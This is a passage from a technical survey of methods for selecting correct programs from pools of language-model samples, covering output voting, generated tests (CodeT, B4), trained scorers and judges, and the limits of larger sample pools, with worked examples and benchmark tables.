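The untrained models scored about as well as 512 random inputs did in the main experiment (78.9 and 44.2). Agentic Verifier kept most of its gain with only 64 inputs, scoring within 0.5 points of its 512-input score on LiveCodeBench and within 1.3 points on OJBench.

### A "correct" program that was wrong

Agentic Verifier can also expose errors in a benchmark. One problem gives a list of numbers and lets the player repeatedly remove two neighbouring numbers, scoring the difference between them each time. The task is to find the highest possible total. Two candidates had passed all the benchmark's tests, but the model found this input, on which one returned 159 and the other 167:

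[98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96]

A total of 159 is reachable. Removing 98 and 77 scores 21, removing 86 and 25 scores 61, and removing 2 and 79, which are now neighbours, scores 77, leaving 96. This is the maximum because the number left over must have an even count of numbers on each side. Only 98, 2, 25 and 96 qualify, and the best totals for those are 157, 99, 122 and 159.

The other program reached 167 by pairing 98 with 2 and 96 with 25. Neither pair can become neighbours until the 77 and 79 between them are removed, and the program never removes them. This shortcut gives the right answer on many inputs, which explains how the program passed the tests. An oracle that relies on those tests would have accepted it.

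### What a vote does with a better input

The input in that example showed that the programs differ, but determining which was right required analyzing the rules. A vote uses only the number of programs on each side, so whether a better input helps depends on why the wrong programs were in the majority.

Suppose ten programs should return the largest number in a list, and only four are correct. Three others start their search from 0, so they fail on lists of negative numbers, and the remaining three skip the last element:

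| Programs | [3, 1, 2] | [−2, −5] | [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 start from 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 skip the last element | 3 | −2 | 1 |

All ten programs agree on [3, 1, 2], so a vote on that input alone leaves a random choice among them, which is right 40% of the time. Each of the other two inputs exposes one bug, and seven programs return the right output on each. Only the correct programs are in the majority on all three inputs, so the vote selects a correct program even though six of the ten are wrong.

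Now suppose that all six wrong programs start from 0. On [−2, −5], six programs return 0 and four return −2, so the vote returns a wrong program. This input lowers the selector's chance of being right from 40% to zero. An input that separates correct programs from wrong ones can therefore lower accuracy when the wrong programs share one mistake, and no further input will split their cluster.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe drew 100 programs per LiveCodeBench problem, half from GPT-4o and half from Claude 3 Haiku. They clustered the programs by their outputs on inputs that GPT-4o wrote, and returned an answer only if the largest cluster was big enough. The share of wrong answers among those returned fell from about 65% to 2%. They checked the few remaining errors by hand and found that these too came from misread problem descriptions. A stricter threshold brought the share to 0%, but the system then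 answered only 15.6% of the problems.

A person can often settle a disagreement on a small input, for instance by checking that 6 is not abundant. The selectors S* and ExPairT-LLM have a language model judge the differing outputs. *BACE* (2026), which develops programs and tests together, turns each discriminating input into two tests, one expecting each output. At least one of them must be wrong, and BACE relies on the evidence it has accumulated about the other programs and tests to filter it out.

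## Generated tests with expected outputs

A test consists of an input and an expected output, which is evidence that does not depend on how many programs agree. In the example of ten programs that should return the largest number in a list, six returned 0 for [−2, −5] and outvoted the four that returned −2. Those six would fail a test with −2 as the expected output.

The value of a test depends on where its expected output comes from. Problem statements often include a few examples, which are nearly always right. A language model can write hundreds of tests, but many of its expected outputs are wrong, sometimes because it misread the problem in the same way when it wrote the programs. A selector can also compute the expected output another way, for instance by solving a database question in Python and comparing the result with that of each SQL query.

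### Filtering by the problem's own examples

The simplest use of expected outputs is the filter on the problem's examples that AlphaCode and symbolic partitioning apply before they group programs. *DOCE* reports results for this filter with 50 programs per problem from CodeLlama-7B, an open model from Meta. On its own, the filter returns the first program that passes every example. The table compares it with a vote on exact outputs and with a vote among the programs that survive the filter (percentage of problems solved):

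| Benchmark | Random pick | Vote | Filter | Filter, then vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 30.2 | 49.5 | 59.7 | 70.1 | 76.2 |
| MBPP+ | 41.9 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.3 | 23.7 | 29.6 | 38.7 | 44.1 |

The filter alone recovered 53% to 64% of the gap between a random pick and the oracle, the vote alone recovered 34% to 53%, and the two together recovered 82% to 91%. They probably combine well because they remove different errors. A few examples can eliminate a popular mistake that would have won the vote, as in Cho and colleagues' experiments with symbolic partitioning. The vote then removes rarer mistakes that the examples miss.

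Two features of the experiment inflate these figures. The vote used the inputs from the benchmark's own tests, as did the vote of Launer and colleagues. The programs were also sampled at high temperatures (1.6 for the short functions and 1.2 for LiveCodeBench), which makes a random pick a weak baseline. On HumanEval+, greedy decoding solved 39.0% of the problems, almost nine percentage points more than a random pick.

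### How CodeT weighs programs against tests

Without examples, the model has to write the tests itself. CodeT, from Chen and colleagues, uses one model for both jobs:

1. The model writes 100 programs from a description. The team removed the examples from the descriptions so that the model could not copy them into its tests.
2. The same model receives the description, an empty function body, a comment about checking the function and the word `assert`, which begins a test in Python. It completes the line with an input and an expected output. From 100 such samples, the method keeps up to 500 tests.
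3. Every program runs on every test, and the programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
4. The method scores each group and returns a program from the one with the highest score.

These groups are coarser than behavioural clusters, because two programs that fail a test with different wrong outputs can stay together. The main text of the paper gives the score as

score = programs in the group × tests they pass

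Suppose that six wrong programs pass 4 tests and three correct programs pass 7. The wrong group scores 24 and the correct group 21, so the selector returns a wrong program. The experiments, however, used a formula that appears only in the appendix:

score = √(programs in the group) × tests they pass

The wrong group now scores 9.8 and the correct group 12.1. Chen and colleagues chose the square root because they considered the number of tests passed more important than the number of programs that behave alike. On HumanEval, the square root did better than the plain product for all three Codex models they tried.

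Taking the square root of the number of programs reverses the outcome on at least one real problem, which asks for a function that removes the vowels from a text. Of the sampled programs, 41 left in the upper-case vowels and passed 147 tests, while 31 correct ones passed 170. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gives the wrong group the higher score, 6,027 to 5,270. With the square root, the correct group scores higher, about 947 to 941.

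The next table shows how much each half of the score contributes on HumanEval. "Programs only" returns a program from the largest group, and "tests only" returns one from the group that passes the most tests:

| Codex model | Greedy decoding | Programs only | Tests only | CodeT | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 41.2 | 29.9 | 44.5 | 77.4 |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0 | 44.4 | 35.0 | 50.2 | 84.1 |
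| code-davinci-002 | 47.0 | 55.9 | 58.4 | 65.8 | 92.1 |

For the two weaker models, choosing by tests alone did worse than greedy decoding. In one problem, programs had to determine whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. Six wrong programs checked only whether there was a withdrawal, and they passed 255 tests, while the 79 correct programs passed 248. Some tests must have been wrong, but the number of correct programs outweighed them.

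The quality of the tests had a large effect. When code-davinci-002 wrote the tests for programs from InCoder, a much weaker model, CodeT's score on MBPP rose from 34.4% to 50.3%. Leaving the examples in the problem descriptions, so that the model could copy correct expected outputs into its tests, raised code-davinci-002's own CodeT score on HumanEval from 65.8% to 74.8%, although its greedy score hardly changed. On harder contest problems, adding CodeT to the example filter lowered the score from 9.9% to 9.6%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to poor tests.

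On 53 of the 164 problems, code-cushman-001's pool contained a correct program but CodeT's top group was wrong. Chen and colleagues examined these failures by hand. They attributed about 20% to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, corner cases that no test covered and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem. In one problem, the program must sort a list in a direction that depends on "sum(first index value, last index value)". Three programs correctly added the first and last values and passed 158 tests. Four programs added up the whole list and passed 138. Although CodeT's score uses only the square root of group size, the wrong group won by 276 to 274.

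### What one test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a single result should change a selector's belief in a program. Let r be the probability that a test's expected output is right, a the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. A correct program passes exactly those tests that are right. When a program passes a test, the odds that it is correct are therefore multiplied by

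r / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

and when it fails, by

(1 − r) / (1 − r·a − (1 − r)·b)

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, measured such values for CodeGen, an open model, on HumanEval. About 20% of its programs and 30% of its tests were right, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1. The initial odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A pass multiplies them by 0.3/0.19, or about 1.6, which raises the probability that the program is correct from 20% to 28%. The table repeats the calculation for more reliable tests and for a higher value of b:

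| Right tests (r) | Wrong programs that pass a wrong test (b) | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 28% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 38% | 4% |
| 30% | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| 90% | 60% | 35% | 4% |

A reliable test is most informative when a program fails it. A pass means less, because many wrong programs pass right tests too.

If the same misunderstanding affects both programs and tests, b rises because the wrong programs return the wrong tests' expected outputs. With unreliable tests, as in the third row, a pass then makes a program less likely to be correct, and choosing the program with the most passes is worse than choosing at random. With reliable tests, the same increase in b makes little difference.

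More tests cannot remove this problem if they all share one reading of the description. Suppose that all the tests are right with probability 0.9, that they otherwise all follow the same misreading, and that 60% of the wrong programs follow it too and so pass every wrong test. Passing any number of tests can then multiply the odds that a program is correct by at most 0.9/(0.1 × 0.6), or 15, which raises a 20% probability to 79%. If the tests made errors independently, as in the second row of the table, passing ten would multiply the odds by about 7,000.

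### B4 and the best choice when both sides are unreliable

B4 applies this reasoning to the whole table of passes and failures. It takes each CodeT group in turn and supposes that its programs are the correct ones and that the tests they pass are the right ones. It then estimates how probable that assumption is, given all the results, and returns a program from the most probable group. The score is

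B(n1 + 1, m1 − n1 + 1) × B(n0 + 1, m0 − n0 + β) × B(x + α, N − x + 1) × B(y + α, M − y + 1)

Here the group contains x of the N programs, which pass y of the M tests. The other programs pass n1 of their m1 runs on the supposedly right tests and n0 of their m0 runs on the supposedly wrong tests. B is the beta function, which averages over r, a, b and the share of correct programs, so the user does not have to know them. Choosing a large β means assuming that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, and a large α favours groups with many programs and many tests.

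Suppose the earlier example has nine tests. The three correct programs pass seven of them, and the six wrong programs pass two of those seven plus the other two. With β = 10,000 and α = 1,000, one of the settings that Chen and colleagues tested on real programs, the correct group scores about 19 times higher than the wrong one. With β = α = 10, which they used for simulations, the wrong group scores about 3 million times higher. Raising β alone is enough to reverse this second result. Treating the correct group as correct implies 12 cases of a wrong program passing a wrong test, while treating the wrong group as correct implies 15. A larger β penalizes the three extra cases more heavily.

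The same analysis shows when simpler rules fail. Choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes almost certain to succeed as the number of right tests grows, but almost certain to fail as the number of wrong programs grows, because eventually one of them passes more tests by luck. For CodeT's plain product, the outcome in a large pool depends on whether

p(correct) × tests the correct programs pass > p(wrong group) × tests that group passes

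This is the condition for a majority vote, weighted by tests. In the earlier case, where 20% of programs were correct and 35% shared a mistake, an unweighted majority vote fails in large pools. CodeT's product would succeed if the correct programs passed more than 1.75 times as many tests as the mistaken ones. The square-root version would need only 1.32 times as many.

B4's experiments used problems whose pools held at least one correct and one wrong program, so an oracle would score 100%. The table gives results for β = 100,000 and α = 1,000:

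| Benchmark and model | Random pick | Vote | Tests only | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5 | 44.8 | 28.6 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval, Codex | 39.2 | 55.0 | 57.8 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| MBPP, Codex | 55.1 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| APPS competition problems, Codex | 7.9 | 3.1 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

On average, B4 scored 6% to 8% higher than CodeT in relative terms, and 10% to 12% higher on problems where fewer than half the programs were correct. B4's lead was largest on the hardest set, where the vote did worse than a random pick. Some of the lead may come from settings that happen to suit these benchmarks, since Chen and colleagues leave tuning on separate data to future work. They also define CodeT by the plain product, so their comparison may use a weaker version than the one in the original experiments. B4 assumes that errors in programs and tests are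 independent, and they acknowledge that b can rise when a model misinterprets a problem.

### Counting tests against counting programs

CodeT multiplies two estimates of the probability that a program is correct: the share of other programs that behave like it and the share of tests that it passes. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, call a model "code-test calibrated" if, for every program, the probability that another sampled program behaves the same equals the probability that a sampled set of tests accepts it. With a calibrated model, counting matching programs and counting passed tests would work equally well.

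They found that counting tests worked better, so current models are not calibrated. Their experiments used ten programs and ten sets of tests per task on three Python benchmarks. BigCodeBenchHard has 148 tasks that use many software libraries, QiskitHumanEvalSim has 143 quantum programming tasks, and LeetCodeDataset has 228 recent puzzles. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B:

| Benchmark | Random pick | B4 | Most tests passed | Oracle | Gap recovery, most tests passed |
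|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard | 27.4 | 33.2 | 35.4 | 46.4 | 42% |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim | 52.7 | 60.6 | 63.2 | 67.8 | 69% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 18.6 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 28.6 | 65% |

The simple count matched or beat B4 here, although it lost clearly in B4's own experiments. The results probably differ because the pools here held 10 programs rather than 50 or 100, so there were fewer chances for a wrong program to pass many tests by luck, and because Qwen3 probably writes more accurate tests than the models of 2022 and 2023. Menet and colleagues report the precision of Qwen3's tests, meaning the share of positive results that are right, as 41% on BigCodeBenchHard, 73% on QiskitHumanEvalSim and 74% on LeetCodeDataset. Gap recovery was lowest on BigCodeBenchHard, where the tests were least precise.

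The table uses a soft count, which gives a program credit for each test it passes. A strict count gives credit for a set of tests only if the program passes all of them. If each of ten tests has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole set has only a 35% chance, and a single wrong test makes every correct program fail the set. For GPT-OSS-120B on QiskitHumanEvalSim, the soft count scored 54.1%, the strict count 48.5% and a random pick 42.0%.

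Menet and colleagues also prove that soft comparison of programs is less noisy than strict comparison. Suppose two programs agree on 80% of all tests and a selector runs ten. Strict comparison finds them identical only 11% of the time, while the share of tests on which they agree stays fairly close to 80%. Soft comparison has a signal-to-noise ratio (the squared average divided by the variance) about 330 times higher. Less noise does not guarantee a better estimate, though. On LeetCodeDataset, the strict count of tests had a rank correlation of 0.815 with true correctness, compared with 0.757 for the soft count. The soft counts still chose correct programs more often in most comparisons.

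In another experiment, Qwen3-235B revised its programs and tests over ten rounds, using the results of its own tests. When it received the results of the benchmark's tests instead, its final score was 30.7 points higher on BigCodeBenchHard and 16.1 points higher on QiskitHumanEvalSim, but no higher on LeetCodeDataset. LeetCode descriptions usually contain examples, unlike those in the other two sets. Menet and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity in the descriptions, which running code cannot resolve. When they added a description of the hidden tests, with examples, to the QiskitHumanEvalSim tasks, the gain from ten rounds of revision rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

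### How many tests to write

With about ten tests per problem, CodeT raised code-davinci-002's HumanEval score by 9.5 points, half of the 18.8-point gain with up to 500 tests. Adding tests increases running time, because every program has to run on every test. In one of Menet and colleagues' experiments, running the programs took 21.5 hours, while generating the programs and tests took 12.7 hours.

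*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) introduces CodeRM-8B, a small model for writing tests, and uses more tests on problems where they are likely to matter. A majority vote of the generated tests selects the program. A second component predicts the pass rate for each problem and sets the number of tests accordingly, since no tests are needed when the candidate programs are all right or all wrong. Tests from CodeRM-8B and from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B both improved the results of four code-writing models on three benchmarks. Adjusting the number of tests helped more on a benchmark with harder problems than on HumanEval+.

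### Obtaining the answer by another route

A model that writes a test has to produce the expected output from scratch. LLMCodeChoice, a selector from 2024, instead finds inputs on which the candidates differ, runs the candidates and asks a language model which of their outputs is correct. In the example of the largest number in a list, the model would only have to choose between 0 and −2 for the input [−2, −5]. This limits arithmetic slips, but a model that misunderstands the problem can still confidently choose the wrong output.

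Li, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *DPC*, replace that judgement with a calculation, for database queries. Real databases are too large for a model to read, so their method builds a small one:

1. It runs all the candidate queries on the real database and groups them by result. It then takes one query from each of the two largest groups.
2. A model selects the tables and columns that the two queries need, and the system checks the selection by running both queries on an empty copy.
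3. The model fills the tables with invented rows. If the two queries still return the same result, it tries again, up to a limit of three attempts.
4. The model answers the question on the small database with a Python program, which it can correct if the program crashes.
5. The selector returns the query whose result is closer to the Python result.

Suppose the question is how many orders each customer has placed. One query lists only customers with orders, and the other also lists those with none. Both return the same result if every customer in the database has ordered something. In a small database where Ana has two orders and Ben has none, only the second query returns a zero for Ben. A Python program that goes through the customers one by one would probably include him. To compare results, the system first converts dates, decimals and missing values to a common format. It then pairs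 up the rows to maximise their overlap and penalises unmatched rows.

Li and colleagues tested the method with five queries per question on 500 questions from BIRD and 2,147 from Spider. The table gives execution accuracy on BIRD:

| Model | Random pick | Vote | Multiple choice by a model | DPC | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 37.0 | 46.4 | 43.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 | 53.4 | 58.8 |
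| GPT-5 | 46.0 | 49.4 | 50.4 | 51.2 | 56.4 |

On BIRD, DPC recovered about half of the gap for all three models, while the vote recovered 28% to 46%. On Spider, DPC recovered 30% to 42% and the vote 6% to 34%. DPC came first in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but it beat the vote by 6 to 11 questions on BIRD, so its advantage for any single model is uncertain. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DPC took about 4.2 seconds per question and the vote took 0.8.

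DPC changes the vote's answer only when it prefers the second-largest group, and it is sometimes wrong to do so. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on BIRD, it kept the correct answer on 97.0% of the questions where the vote was right and found it on 21.4% of those where the vote was wrong, gaining roughly a dozen questions and losing seven. DPC cannot return a correct query from any group smaller than the second-largest. The same model writes the SQL and the Python program, so both can reflect the same misreading of the question.

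Li and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. Without the model that generates the rows, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 46.2%, slightly below the vote's accuracy. Without the Python solution, it fell to 47.0%, a difference of three questions. These differences are too small to show that the second route to the answer, rather than the discriminating data, produced the gain.

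## Scoring each program with a trained model

A scorer is a model that reads the task description and one candidate program and estimates how likely the program is to be correct. The selector returns the candidate with the highest score, so a single correct program can beat any number of wrong ones that agree with each other. The selector also doesn't have to run the programs, which matters when a program needs missing libraries, belongs to an unfinished project, or might delete files. In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave these reasons for building one of the first scorers for general-purpose code.

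### Labels from test runs

Inala and colleagues trained their scorer, CodeRanker, in three steps:

1. A code model wrote 100 programs for each training problem in APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems.
2. The team ran every program on the problem's tests and recorded the result as its label.
3. CodeBERT, a small pretrained model with 125 million parameters, learned to predict the label from the description and the program.

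The score is the probability that the trained model gives to the label "correct". Tests are necessary only during training.

A right-or-wrong label discards most of the information from a test run. The fault-aware version separates programs that crash from programs that finish with the wrong output. It can also split crashes into ten types, such as an undefined variable or a timeout, and wrong outputs into nine, such as the wrong type (one program returned the word "vole" where the test expected 775). Scorers trained on these finer labels did better than those trained on right-or-wrong labels, especially for weak code models, where the training sets held up to 40 wrong programs for every correct one.

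The table shows the results for pools of 100 programs from Codex (percentage of problems solved):

| Benchmark | Random pick | CodeRanker | Oracle | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, validation problems | 26.0 | 39.6 | 100 | 18% |
| APPS, test problems | 3.8 | 4.5 | 24.1 | 3% |
| HumanEval | 26.3 | 32.3 | 88.4 | 10% |
| MBPP | 36.4 | 41.8 | 84.8 | 11% |

The validation result overstates the scorer's benefit because Inala and colleagues included only problems for which Codex had written at least one correct program, and they used the same problems to choose the best version of the scorer. On the 5,000 test problems, which were harder, the scorer increased the number solved by 35.

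The trained model learned to recognise crashes much better than wrong answers. On the test problems, the share of selected programs that ran without an error rose from 59.6% to 73.4%, while the share that were correct rose by only 0.7 points. A selector that can run the programs can reduce crashes in the same way without any training.

### Four kinds of score

Later work gets its scores from four sources:

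- **The generator's likelihood**, the mean log-probability from the Codex results, needs no training.
- **A classifier**, such as CodeRanker, gives the probability that a program is correct.
- **A reward model** learns from pairs in which one answer is better. With the usual Bradley-Terry loss, it learns scores r such that the better answer wins with probability σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only differences count, so the scores can rank programs for one problem without showing whether any of them is right. General reward models learn mostly from preferences about all kinds of answers.
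- **A reasoning judge** writes an analysis before its verdict. The selector can sample several analyses and use the share that end in "yes" as the score.

Likelihood is usually the weakest way to choose a program. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, tested selectors on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. For the six models that exposed their probabilities, choosing the most likely of ten programs solved 35.5% of VerilogEval-v2 problems, against 41.8% for greedy decoding, and it was worse for all six. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) found likelihood the weakest selector on 150 LiveCodeBench problems, with eight programs from each of two models. In *SecCodePRM* (2026), both reward models tested beat likelihood at choosing among 20 programs on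 CWEval, a benchmark that checks code for security as well as function.

### Small judge models

The clearest recent gains come from small classifiers. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had five small models each write ten programs per task for 722 Java tasks. They removed duplicates and incomplete programs, then labelled the rest as correct or incorrect by running the benchmarks' tests. This gave them 19,484 programs for training and 5,641 for testing, from separate tasks. About 30% of the programs were correct.

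They measured agreement with the tests by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Before training, the small models scored between 0 and 0.35, and the smallest gave every program the same verdict. After training, they scored between 0.45 and 0.57, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.54 without special training. Training made the judges stricter. Llama-3.2-3B went from accepting 48% of the wrong programs to accepting 8%, but it also rejected more correct ones.

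The judge outputs a single token, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The probability it assigns to that token is its confidence c, and the program's score is c after a 1 and 1 − c after a 0. Verdicts that the judges gave with high confidence were right more often.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved with ten programs per task. The judge is a trained Qwen2.5 Coder with 3 billion parameters, and RankEF is an earlier scorer from 2024. The last column shows the result of a single attempt by the largest model Crupi and colleagues used from the generator's family.

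| Generator | Random pick | Likelihood | RankEF | Trained judge | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 32.4 | 33.6 | 36.6 | 44.7 | 42.9 |
| OpenCoder 1.5B | 37.4 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 45.2 | 52.1 | 48.7 |
| Phi-4 mini | 18.9 | 22.1 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 42.4 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 47.2 | 54.3 |

The judge beat likelihood and random choice for every generator, with gains from 4.8 points for Gemma to 21.7 for Phi. Gemma tended to repeat the same program, which left the judge fewer distinct programs to choose from. For Qwen, generating and judging ten programs took 19.7 seconds on a consumer graphics card, while the 32-billion-parameter model took 6.7 seconds on hardware costing about 17 times as much. Crupi and colleagues do not report oracle scores, so it is unknown how much of the gap to oracle selection the judge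 closed.

Adding details of each failure to the scorer's training data brought no significant benefit, unlike in CodeRanker, possibly because newer models have already learned to recognise common kinds of error. Adding a second and third judge didn't help much either. With Qwen's programs, accuracy fell from 52.1% with one judge to 49.5% with two and 49.7% with three.

Crupi and colleagues read 223 wrong programs that the best judge had accepted. In 60% of them, the judge had missed an error in the algorithm, and another 11% lacked a check for missing values. These errors survive a simple filter on examples. The training and test tasks came from the same benchmarks, and the same five models wrote the programs for both, so a judge may do less well on a new kind of task.

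### General reward models and untrained judges

A scorer that has not learned from code failures is worse at choosing programs. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing among eight programs per LiveCodeBench problem. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model, reached 37.7%, while CURE, which writes tests and runs the programs on them, reached 43.6%.

Zhu and colleagues trained their own scorer on programs that a model had written while it trained on 24,000 contest problems with reliable tests. The programs vary widely in quality because the model improved during training. A program counted as good only if it passed every test. An earlier code reward model had also accepted programs that passed more than 80% of the tests, but this looser rule led to worse selection in their experiments. They also added correct solutions to other problems as bad examples, so that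 the scorer could not succeed by favouring tidy code regardless of the task. The scorer chose about as well as methods that generate and run tests, with a tenth of the delay.

The domain a reward model was trained on also matters. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) used a reward model for steps in mathematical reasoning to guide Python code generation, and accuracy fell in both experiments. The study used this model because no step-by-step reward model for code met its licence and task requirements.

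Asking an untrained model to judge the candidates also gives small gains. For five models in Cho and colleagues' HumanEval+ experiments, a language-model judge choosing among five programs changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +2.8 points. Training the judge to reason may help. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose among several answers. The trained model consistently beat majority voting, but its gains were larger and more reliable in mathematics than in programming.

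### Why a larger pool can hurt

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p per program. A checker accepts a correct program with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the selector returns an accepted program at random. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability that the returned program is correct. Each program is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and it is accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). With N programs,

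success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted programs that are correct, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one program.

Suppose 5% of the sampled programs are correct (p = 5%) and a checker accepts every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones (f = 5%). Out of 1,000 programs, it accepts on average 50 correct ones and 47.5 wrong ones, so only about 51% of the accepted programs are correct. Drawing more samples cannot raise the success rate above that share.

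An exact checker has an f of 0, so every program it accepts is correct. Even if it rejected half the correct programs, 100 samples would give a 92% chance of success, because the model can write another program after a rejection. Proof checkers for formal mathematics accept only correct proofs, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, but tests and scorers for ordinary programs can accept incorrect ones.

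The ceiling also limits what a weak model can gain from many attempts. In the example, a stronger model that solves 60% of such problems in one attempt will always beat the weaker model with this checker, however many attempts the weaker one makes. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern with real tests. For several weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of this effect came from the tests on a subset of the tasks. If a wrong program does more harm than a correct one does good, a low ceiling can make not trying the best choice.

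So far, extra programs have brought no benefit beyond the ceiling, but they have done no harm. Harm becomes possible when the selector takes the top score. Suppose that 1% of wrong programs look so convincing that they outscore every correct program, and that every correct program outscores the other 99%. The selector now succeeds only if the pool has a correct program and no convincing wrong one. With p still at 5%, a program is wrong and convincing with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so

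success = (1 − 0.0095)^N − (1 − 0.0095 − 0.05)^N

The first term is the chance that the pool has no convincing wrong program. The second term removes the pools that also have no correct program.

| Programs | Exact checker | Checker that accepts 5% of wrong programs | Top score, 1% of wrong programs convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 37% |
| 30 | 79% | 49% | 59% |
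| 100 | 99% | 51% | 38% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 51% | 6% |

The scorer in the last column ranks almost every pair of programs correctly, and it does better than the checker when choosing from 30 programs. When choosing from 300, it is hardly better than one random sample, because a pool that large nearly always contains a wrong program that the scorer rates highly.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this effect for any scorer. Let Q(u) be the share of correct programs among those that score higher than a fraction u of the model's programs for the problem. The expected success of choosing the top score is then

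V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

The weight N·u^(N−1) shifts towards u = 1 as N grows. With pools of 64 programs, nearly half the selected programs come from the top 1% of scores. A larger pool can hurt only if Q falls somewhere as scores rise, and in the example Q drops to zero for the top 0.95% of scores. Such a drop barely changes average ranking accuracy.

Whether Q eventually falls as samples are added depends on the scorer's errors. Gui and colleagues show that more samples keep helping if each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. If extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, a very high score can become uninformative, and the advantage over a random pick eventually disappears. If errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, the selected answer can be worse than a random pick, even with normally distributed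 errors.

Such failures are rare with real reward models. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 answers per question, and found failures only on code. On contest problems, a reward model that Ma and colleagues used as a baseline also did worse with 64 programs than with 8. As a precaution, Gui and colleagues use half of a labelled set to check whether a scorer's top-ranked answers are worse than average. If so, they limit the pool to the size that worked best on that half. The check reliably predicted when a limit would help on the other half.

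### Dividing computation between sampling and checking

The same computation can be used for more programs, a stronger generator or more checks of each program. Iyengar proposes a planner, SPLIT, that decides how to divide the computation based on a small pilot, typically 32 answers per task with known correctness. SPLIT estimates how the solve rate varies between tasks and how often the checker errs, then predicts the success of each way of dividing it.

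Repeated attempts help much less when some problems are far harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one for 96% of the problems, but the actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of them. As with ensembles, a second generator also helps less when it fails on the same problems as the first.

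Repeated checks have a similar weakness. Iyengar used eight language-model judges to compare one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine verdicts. On MATH-500, taking the majority raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers grew by the larger factor, so the extra checks brought almost no gain. Many wrong answers passed most of the judges. On GPQA, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine checks raised success by 1.2 points with 4 answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

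On unseen tasks, SPLIT stayed within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one task. Its advantage was small for code. On contest problems, with public tests as the checker, SPLIT was 0.46 to 0.62 points below the best choice and always using the strongest model was 0.94 below, but the difference was not significant. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score threshold for accepting a patch depended on the number of patches. With one patch, accepting only scores above 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a wrongly rejected patch had no replacement. A lenient threshold worked best with two patches, and a stricter one with four or more.

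The formula also implies that a selector that treats all accepted programs alike gains nothing on a problem by sampling past the first acceptance. On contest problems, stopping at the first accepted program used 5% to 25% less computation for about the same success. Pooling the saved computation and using it on unsolved problems raised success by about half a point.

Iyengar also found that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. On the original HumanEval tests, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that accepted programs from weaker models are more often wrong, because Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, while theirs is the share of passing programs that are wrong. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and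 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weaker model is right 20% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 6% of its passing programs are wrong.

### Combining a scorer with test results

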